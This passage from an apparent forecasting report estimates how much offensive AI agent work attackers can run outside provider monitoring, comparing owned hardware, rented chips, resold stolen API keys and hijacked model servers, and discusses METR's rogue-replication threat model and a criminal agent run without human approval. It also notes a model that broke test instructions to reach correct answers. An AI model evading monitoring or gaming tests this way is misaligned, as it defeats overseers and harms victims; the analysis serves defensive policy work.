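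Machines in the same room don't have this problem, because a cable between them adds far less delay. By our calculation, four 512 GB Macs have enough memory for Kimi K3 at 4 bits and cost about $89,000. We don't know how fast they would run it, but a group with a modest budget could probably run one of the strongest open-weight models without a data centre.

Each machine can run its own copy of a 27-billion-parameter model and receive only a short description of its next task, so small agents don't need to pool resources. A thousand machines in separate homes can hold about a thousand times as many conversations as one, or try a thousand times as many websites. But they can't finish any single attack faster than one machine can, or do a task beyond the model's ability.

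### Renting, buying and stealing access

An attacker who wants more computing power doesn't have to buy it. The next table compares the main alternatives for a run of 100 million tokens, like those in AISI's network tests. The hosted prices are AISI's, and the other figures are our estimates, based on the central token mix from the cyber section.

| Route | Cost of the run | Who can see the model's text | What could stop it |
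|---|---|---|---|
| Own 512 GB desktop | $24 of hardware | nobody else | seizure of the machine |
| Rented data-centre processors | about $60 for one agent | usually nobody else | the rental company closes the account |
| Hosted open-weight model | $1.19 to $46 | the hosting company | the host bans the user |
| Resold access to a closed model | less than the list price of about $85 | the model's provider and the reseller | the provider cancels the account or key |
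| Hijacked model server | nothing for the attacker | the server's owner, if it keeps logs | the owner secures the server |

The rental estimate assumes four H200 processors at $3 an hour each and the usual hosted speed of GLM-5.3. At that speed, the run takes about five hours. Running several agents at once would lower the cost per run, perhaps to about the same as the desktop's. Renting also avoids the $22,299 purchase. Renting is less private than owning because the rental company knows who pays and can see network traffic, though it doesn't normally read what the model writes.

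Hosted open-weight models are the cheapest legal route. Hosts differ in how closely they monitor users, and a user banned by one can try another. The hacker who breached more than 100 companies in three weeks used tokens worth about $5,000. The $1 million that buys 125 gaming computers would buy 44 512 GB desktops. With one agent each and the same success rate, those desktops would breach about 80 websites in three weeks.

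Stolen access can be larger still. Criminals take over a company's account with a model provider and leave the company to pay, a practice known as LLMjacking. Google's security business Mandiant has dealt with several such cases this year. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases and totalled $1 million at some organisations. At AISI's price for a run with Claude Opus, $100,000 pays for about 1,180 runs of 100 million tokens, which would take one 512 GB desktop two and a half years.

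Much of this access goes on sale. Google reports that some criminals break into accounts and others combine and resell the access. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a similar market that uses stolen keys and bulk-registered accounts to sell access to American models at a steep discount. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets also sell AI-powered hacking services, so a customer can pay someone else to do the work.

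Providers can still monitor resold access to some extent, because the tokens pass through their computers. But they can't link the text to the person who requested it, because the account belongs to a victim or a reseller. If a provider bans the account, the attacker only has to buy another one.

Attackers who hijack a private server avoid the model provider entirely. In October, Symantec's researchers described an AI agent that searches for unprotected model servers and uses the models on them to plan and carry out attacks. The researchers found the agent when its operators sent its full instructions to a decoy server. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the instructions allow up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The operators pay nothing for the computing power, stay anonymous and avoid account bans.

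If each step generated 214 tokens, the median that Zhu and colleagues found for coding agents, 100,000 steps would produce about 21 million tokens, which would take a 512 GB desktop more than six days. But 100,000 is only the limit in the instructions. The decoy didn't carry out those instructions, so it can't show how far the agent gets on a real server.

Lenhard's experiment suggests that searching for open servers is much more common than using them. Lenhard's company, Vectoral, put 14 decoy servers online for four weeks and received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. Only about 6% of the addresses sent requests for a model to generate anything, and about three quarters of all requests just checked what was there. Many visitors tested whether a real model was answering, and those who recognised a decoy would have left, so the share of addresses that try to use a real server may be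 higher. Vectoral sells fraud detection, but reporting little misuse doesn't obviously help its sales.

Some of the hijacked servers may be home machines. Markovic lists self-hosted model servers among the targets, and programs such as Ollama and vLLM run on gaming cards as well as in data centres. Owners could therefore contribute to misuse without knowing it, and the share in the table above would have to include their machines.

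### Floor or ceiling

If attackers can get computing power more cheaply elsewhere, the local estimate is a minimum for the unmonitored capacity available to them. Someone who owns an RTX 5090 can add rented or stolen capacity when the card's own isn't enough.

Recent evidence supports this reading. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It explained that attackers combine hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Resellers provide access to models on other people's hardware. Open models could run anywhere, and the quoted explanation doesn't specify whether attackers run them through a hosting company or on a gaming card. The report doesn't suggest that a shortage of computing power is holding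 attackers back.

One argument for treating the local figure as a ceiling is that the other routes can be shut off. A company that receives a bill for $100,000 will cancel the stolen key, and a hosting company can start checking its customers. If providers and companies got much better at this, attackers would be left with the machines they own, and the local estimate would be close to the most they could do without supervision. Nobody can cancel a downloaded model, so this capacity would remain however much monitoring improved.

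The ceiling reading is also right for the narrower question of how much harm home machines themselves could do, because hijacked servers don't affect the answer.

For now, the evidence better supports treating the estimate for home machines as a floor, meaning the amount of agent work attackers could still run if every other route closed. The attackers in the best-documented cases used commercial services, and Anthropic's 832 bans show that many attackers accept the risk of monitoring to get a better model.

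Defenders still have ways to counter this extra capacity, despite the rise in attacks. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also described the tools as noisy and easy to detect, though it warned that future ones might not be. More computing power lets attackers try more targets, but it doesn't help them against a target that has fixed its known weaknesses.

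### METR's estimate of millions of workers

In November 2024, when local models were less capable than they are now, the research organisation METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, about AI agents that operate illicitly and outside human control. METR argued that such agents could grow to the equivalent of thousands or millions of human workers.

METR's range isn't specific to home hardware, but we can compare it with our own estimates. By the more cautious conversion in step three, an RTX 5090 that completes 100 tasks a day does the work of about three people. A thousand human-equivalents would need some 330 computers costing $2.7 million, which a large criminal organisation could afford. A million would need 330,000 computers and $2.7 billion, before electricity. The lower end of METR's range is therefore realistic on consumer hardware, but the upper end would require stolen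 machines, data centres or much more efficient models.

These workers would also be limited to the well-defined tasks that a 27-billion-parameter model can do.

Later work has tested parts of METR's argument. In April 2025, AISI's RepliBench found that models could already do many of the component tasks, such as setting up rented cloud computers, but struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies of themselves running reliably. The agent that Symantec caught in 2026 was designed to get its computing power from strangers, so it doesn't need to pass an identity check. But criminals wrote its instructions and take the profits, so it is not the independent population that METR described.

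### Compute thresholds and export controls

Governments often regulate AI through computing power. The European Union's AI Act applies extra rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and US export controls restrict sales of the most powerful chips. Puri argues that neither approach reaches small models, and that tightening the limits enough to reach them would stop ordinary work first.

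The training threshold of 10²⁵ operations is far above the compute used to train the models in this estimate. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of text. A 27-billion-parameter model would reach the threshold only after about 62 trillion tokens. Qwen4-35B-A3B, with 3 billion active parameters, would need more than 550 trillion, an implausibly large amount of text. Lowering the threshold enough to include it would also cover a great many harmless models.

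To test whether limits on *running* models could work, Puri estimated the computation in five ordinary jobs and concluded that each needs more computation than any of the simulated campaigns, but Puri's figures don't support this. The table gives Puri's estimates for the ordinary jobs and our calculation for two of the campaigns. For the campaigns, we multiplied Puri's ranges for the number and length of messages by two operations per parameter, for models of 2 to 30 billion parameters.

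| Job | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing calls at a 20-person call centre, one day | 10–100 |
| Checking emails for phishing at a 1,000-person company, one day | 100–1,000 |
| Recognising objects from a self-driving car, four hours | 10,000–100,000 |
| Predicting the structure of 559 proteins | 100,000–1 million |
| Training a recommendation system once | 1–10 million |
| Phishing campaign against one company | 1,000–750,000 |
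| Political botnet | 10,000–600,000 |

Only training the recommendation system clearly needs more computation than both campaigns. The call centre needs less than either. The email figure seems wrong, because 100 emails of 100 tokens for each of 1,000 employees is 10 million tokens, but Puri uses 800,000. Correcting this raises the email job to about 10,000 trillion operations, the bottom of the botnet's range. The two office jobs also cover one day, while the campaigns cover two to four weeks.

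Puri's practical conclusion still holds after the correction, because the computing ranges of botnets and ordinary use overlap too much for any limit to separate them. An RTX 5090 reading text with a 27-billion-parameter model for one day does about 8 million trillion operations, 13 times as many as the largest botnet needs. A rule strict enough to stop the botnet would have to restrict what people do with a gaming card in an afternoon. Export controls on data-centre chips would not help either, since a few gaming cards are enough to run the botnet.

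The main counterargument is that controls can limit the scale of campaigns, even if they can't prevent small ones. Puri accepts this for threats that grow with computing power, such as mass surveillance and drone swarms, but replies that a small campaign can still do great damage.

The estimates in this section support the counterargument for network attacks more than for fraud. Restricting chips would barely affect scammers, who already have computing power to spare. But the hacker's intrusion campaign kept about 55 agents running, and giving each one its own 512 GB desktop would cost $1.2 million. The strongest open-weight models need still more memory, so fewer data-centre chips would make large campaigns with them harder to run.

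This works only if the controls reach the chips that attackers use. Export controls govern where companies can ship processors, but a hacker can rent or hijack one in another country without moving it. Rules that make hosting companies check their customers, or that make stolen keys easier to cancel, would address renting and hijacking directly. They would not affect home machines, but those currently cost more to use for large network attacks.

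## Projecting the estimate forward

The figures so far describe machines and models available in December 2026. A forecast for a later date has to project three trends. The first is hardware, which determines how fast a machine runs a given model and how much that speed costs. The second is efficiency, which determines how large a model must be to reach a given level of ability. The third is the capability lag, which is how long a model that fits on one card takes to match a leading closed model. Hardware mainly affects the number of runs per month. Efficiency and the lag provide two ways to estimate when a small model will be good enough.

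### Hardware gets faster, but not cheaper

The memory bandwidth of the best gaming card rose from 936 GB per second in the RTX 3090 (2020) to 1,800 GB per second in the RTX 5090 (2025), about 16% a year. Memory capacity grew from 24 to 32 GB, about 7% a year. Puri charts the bandwidth of MacBook chips and Nvidia's data-centre processors and fits a straight line to each. If bandwidth grows in a straight line, its percentage growth will slow.

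The trend in bandwidth and memory per dollar has reversed. At the RTX 5090's launch price of $1,999, $1,000 bought 900 GB per second of bandwidth and 16 GB of memory. At November's price of about $6,500, it buys 277 GB per second and 5 GB. We therefore project speed per card and treat price as a limit on how many people buy new cards.

Data-centre figures are a poor guide to home machines. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. These totals come from sales of AI chips, so they rise when companies buy more chips, even if no chip gets faster.

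### Three measures of efficiency

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) gave more than 20 small models about a million questions from real chats and standard tests. Accuracy per watt, the share of good answers divided by the processor's average power draw, rose by a factor of 5.3 from 2023 to 2025. They attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better hardware.

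The factor of 3.1 can't continue for long. It measures the rise in the share of questions that local models handled well, from 23.2% to 71.3%, and that share can grow only another 1.4 times before it reaches 100%. Accuracy per watt also ignores speed, because a slow processor scores as well as a fast one that draws the same power. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues counted energy per question, which includes the time taken, the improvement was 18-fold. The main results cover single questions asked one at a time, but two agent benchmarks showed the same broad pattern.

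In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell from April 2024 to October 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest token price available at the time, then fitted a trend that held the score constant. For the models with the best combinations of price and score, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year.

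Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and from competition between companies. To remove both effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any host can offer, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was by a factor of about three a year, but this average covers a wide range. On difficult science questions, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest scores and 1.7 for the lowest. On SWE-bench Verified, the test closest to an agent's work, the data were too sparse to rule out no progress.

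Puri measured model size instead of price, using more than 5,000 open-weight models from a public leaderboard. The size needed to average 35% on six benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year. But 35% was a modest score, since the leaderboard's best model had 52%. Puri also used the 25th percentile of size among the models that reached 35%, not the smallest size. That percentile falls when people upload many small models, even if the smallest capable model stays the same size.

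### Which rates overlap

| Measure | Change per year | What the change includes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per watt, Saad-Falcon and colleagues | 2.3 times | better models and better hardware |
| Price of a fixed score, Gundlach and colleagues | 5–10 times | better models, cheaper hardware and competition |
| The same, open-weight models with hardware removed | 3 times | better models and software |
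| Model size for a fixed score, Puri | 10 times | better small models and tuning for tests |
| Best score of any model, Epoch AI | 14 index points | better methods, larger models and more computing power |

These rates can't be multiplied together because they overlap. Smaller models are one reason that prices fall, and the first and second rates both already include better hardware. Multiplying 2.3 by 7 by 10 would give an improvement of about 160 times a year, or 26,000 times in two years, but it would count the same progress two or three times.

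Bandwidth and model size are separate enough that a projection can multiply the gains from each, since bandwidth is a property of the card and size is a property of the model file. But the owner can use a reduction in size only once, for either speed or capability. If developers can match today's 27-billion-parameter model with a tenth of the parameters, the owner can run the smaller model roughly ten times as fast, or run a new 27-billion-parameter model that is much more capable but no faster than the old one.

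The lag also overlaps with efficiency gains. Small models keep up with the frontier because developers get more ability out of the same number of parameters, so a forecast that starts with the frontier and subtracts a lag already includes those gains.

### Is the single-card lag shrinking?

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fitted a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, and found a gain of 14 points a year. The line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176. So far, the frontier is above the line. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, when the line was at 168 and the top of the interval was 174.

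Epoch's data also include some models small enough to run on one card. The table shows those that set a record for their size, and we matched each one with the first closed model to reach the same score.

| Single-card model | Release | Score | First closed model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 131 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 3 months |
| Magistral Small 1.0 | June 2025 | 134 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 9 months |
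| GPT-OSS-20B | August 2025 | 137 | o1, December 2024 | 8 months |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, 35B-A3B | February 2026 | 144 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 11 months |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | April 2026 | 145 | o3, April 2025 | 12 months |

A line through these five models' scores rises about 11 points a year, more slowly than the frontier, so the lag seems to have grown. The evidence is thin because most of the scores could be wrong by about three points, equivalent to two or three months, and Epoch doesn't score every small model. The table also stops before Qwen3.8-27B, the model behind our ten-month estimate. Still, the table shows no sign that the single-card lag is shrinking.

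Open-weight models as a whole have been catching up with closed models. Citizen Hacker's *The Metric* finds that the time they take to match a closed model's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 440 days to 106 in about two years. AISI found that the gap in cyber skills narrowed similarly. But open-weight models have also become much larger, so part of the improvement comes from models that don't fit on any gaming card. Applying the largest models' trend to models that fit on a single card would therefore give dates that are too early.

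### What could slow the trend

High memory prices mainly limit new purchases. A more direct obstacle is that the leading open-weight models may become too large for any home machine. At 4 bits per parameter, the 512 GB Mac Studio can hold about 768 billion parameters, and GLM-5.3 already has 753 billion. If Zhipu's next model is a tenth larger, it won't fit by this estimate.

Stronger quantization lets slightly larger models fit in the same memory. *GLM-5.3*, a report from the German news site KIberblick, gives 217 GB, or 2.3 bits per parameter, as the minimum for running the model, which would fit on a 256 GB desktop. In the experiments described in step one, tool use collapsed below 3 bits, although those models were much smaller.

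Harder tasks also need more tokens. The Decoder describes a study by Lyptus Research that used 291 tasks to measure AI models' time horizon in offensive cyber work. The horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with 10 million, so five times as many tokens made the horizon 3.4 times as long. A home machine needs more time to generate the extra tokens, so a more capable agent may complete fewer tasks a month. Gundlach and colleagues found the same effect in prices. Each level of performance became much cheaper, but the cost of running a whole benchmark stayed flat or rose because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer.

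Developers can also hold back weights. When Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it withheld the weights to strengthen its safeguards first, because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. The weights were released about two weeks later, on 25 August according to noze or 28 August according to KIberblick. A delay that short hardly matters in a forecast whose uncertainty runs to many months. The delay also seems to have achieved little, since GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks in Irregular's tests.

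Moonshot instead removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web. The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering removed about a sixth of the gain over that model. If skill had grown steadily between the two releases, this would amount to a delay of about a sixth of the time between them.

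Neither measure has much effect if another developer releases an equally good model without it. But few companies make the best single-card models, so one company's policy could matter more here than for large models. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best small models from other developers only match the Qwen model that Alibaba had released by August. If Alibaba stopped publishing its weights, progress on single cards might fall back by about four months.

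### A forecast for one card

We forecast when a model that runs on one RTX 5090, or on a later card with 32 GB, will score 160 on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI. This index combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test how well a model constructs exploits. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October. Running a model with that score now takes a 512 GB desktop.

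Closed models passed 160 in April 2026. GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March, and GPT-5.5 later scored 162. The cases below differ in how long small models take to reach 160. All the calculations are our own.

- **High capacity.** Single-card models are no further behind in cyber skills than in general ability. A lag of ten months gives February 2027.
- **Middle.** Single-card models are further behind in cyber skills, as large open-weight models are. Epoch AI puts the lag of open-weight models at four months in general ability, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it at six to seven months in cyber skills, about 1.6 times as long. Multiplying a general single-card lag of 11 months by 1.6 gives 18 months, or October 2027.
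- **Low capacity.** The size needed for a given ability falls only three times a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for prices. GLM-5.3 would have to shrink about sixteenfold, from 753 billion parameters to the 48 billion that fit on the card. Starting in August 2026, that takes two and a half years and gives early 2029.

The middle case multiplies the lag. Adding the extra two or three months instead would move the date to about May 2027. Puri's rate, a tenfold reduction in size each year, gives November 2027, which is close to the middle case. This agreement is only mild support because Puri's rate comes from general tests with a low threshold, and nobody has published a Cyber ECI score for a single-card model.

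To project the number of runs, we start with the RTX 5090 from the cyber section. It takes 10.1 hours to complete a run of 100 million tokens, so it can complete 72 runs a month. We then add 16% a year for faster cards. In the high case, the model generates tokens three times as fast because it uses fewer active parameters or predicts several tokens at once. In the low case, the small model needs three times as many tokens, which is about the ratio of token use between open-weight and closed models in *4DCodeBench*.

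| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single-card model scores 160 | early 2029 | October 2027 | February 2027 |
| Tokens per run | 300 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| Runs per month at that level, end of 2027 | 0 | 84 | 214 |
| Runs per month at that level, end of 2028 | 0 | 97 | 248 |

Someone who keeps an RTX 5090 stays at 72 runs a month in the middle case. All the figures are for one agent at a time, without the gains from batching.

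We put the chance of a match at 55% by the end of 2027 and 80% by the end of 2028. These figures are judgements, not calculated. The best closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, already scored 171 in October. With the same lags, a single card would reach that level in August 2027 in the high case and April 2028 in the middle case.

At GLM-5.3's success rate and token use in the two-hour ExploitGym test, an RTX 5090 running an equally capable model could complete 190 runs a month, about 23 of which would produce an exploit. The 512 GB desktop, which costs more than three times as much, can produce about 15 exploits a month today.

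A recent experiment suggests how much computing a harder project would take. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman, Barry and colleagues (2026) report that GLM-5.3 compromised six recent versions of the Firefox browser, using about $1,000 of computing for each. If GLM-5.3 costs as much per token as AISI paid for GLM-5.2, $1,000 buys 2.2 billion tokens. The card would need nine days to process that many, so it could complete about three such projects a month. Some of the exploits would be out of date before the card finished, because Mozilla had already published the fixes and only had to deliver them to users.

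### Published forecasts

In the conference talk *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicts that one RTX 5090 will run a model in the class of GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months, around the end of 2027. GLM-5.2 scores 152 on Epoch's general index. If single-card models gain 11 points a year, they should reach that score in December 2026, a year earlier than Osman predicts. Osman's date may still be right if "class" includes factual knowledge and reliability on long tasks, which are harder for small models to match than benchmark scores.

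In a post that ℏεsam (2026) shared on X, Yuchen Jin predicts that a gaming PC will run "Fable 5-class intelligence" at a decent speed by the end of 2027. Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June, and the single-card trend reaches that score in November 2027, so Jin's date fits the trend.

Jin, though, is describing a whole PC rather than a graphics card alone. The post's example is DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model that runs at about 24 tokens per second on a PC with an RTX 5090. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes 142 GB, so most of it must sit in the PC's ordinary memory. A PC with enough memory could therefore reach our target before a card alone does, but it would run the model more slowly. At 24 tokens per second, the writing in one run takes 23 hours, which limits the PC to about 31 runs a month.

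Both forecasts are about general ability. Citizen Hacker's projection of when unrestricted models will match Claude Mythos Preview is closer to our question, but it covers open-weight models of any size and is based on five or six data points.

### Common errors

The most common mistake is to base the estimate on a card's best speed on short prompts. In tests by Knoop and Holtmann, long inputs cut an RTX 5090's text generation speed by a factor of 50, and an agent deep in a long task runs much closer to the slower speed.

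People also attribute large models' scores to small models. Our middle forecast is that models running on a gaming card will match GLM-5.3's success rate in ten months, so it is too early to assume that rate for them today.

Counting cached tokens as fresh makes a machine look slower than it is. If our card had to process all 98 million input tokens afresh, a run would take 26 hours instead of 10. If it processed every token at the speed at which it generates output, the run would take 19 days.

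These mistakes can partly cancel out, so a plausible total doesn't show that an estimate is sound. For example, dividing all 100 million tokens by the peak speed in those tests, 4,678 tokens per second, gives 5.9 hours. That is within a factor of two of our estimate of 10.1 hours, even though the calculation uses the wrong speed, the wrong model and the wrong token count.

Dividing a gap in index points by the yearly trend can also give the wrong number of months. Epoch puts the average gap between open-weight and closed models at four months, or 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be about seven months. Because the frontier moves in jumps, it is safer to look up when a closed model first reached a given score.

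### How to score the forecast

The date and the number of runs should be scored separately, since one could be right and the other wrong. The test for the date is a publicly downloadable model that scores at least 160 on the Cyber ECI while running entirely within 32 GB, including its cache. The score must come from the quantized copy that fits on the card. It must also use the October 2026 version of the index, because later changes to the benchmarks could move the scale. If Epoch no longer publishes the index, GLM-5.3's 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts on ExploitBench can serve as a substitute.

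Scorers should discard answers that a model got by cheating. Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 broke the instructions in some of Irregular's tests to reach correct answers, and a small model could do the same. Scorers should also check the set-up if a model does unexpectedly badly. *How far behind are open models* notes that faults at hosting companies can lower an open-weight model's score without anyone noticing.

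To measure the number of runs, someone has to run an agent on the card for several days and record fresh, cached and generated tokens separately, as well as the time spent waiting for tools. If the machine completes 40 runs a month instead of 84, we can tell from those records whether the model was slower or needed more tokens than we assumed.

We can score the two probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If a single-card model reaches 160 by the end of 2027, our 55% forecast scores 0.20. If none does, it scores 0.30.

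Crime figures can't settle either question. Epoch AI and Ipsos polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident, although GLM-5.3 was released between the two polls. A card could reach the forecast level of ability without a detectable change in such a poll's results.
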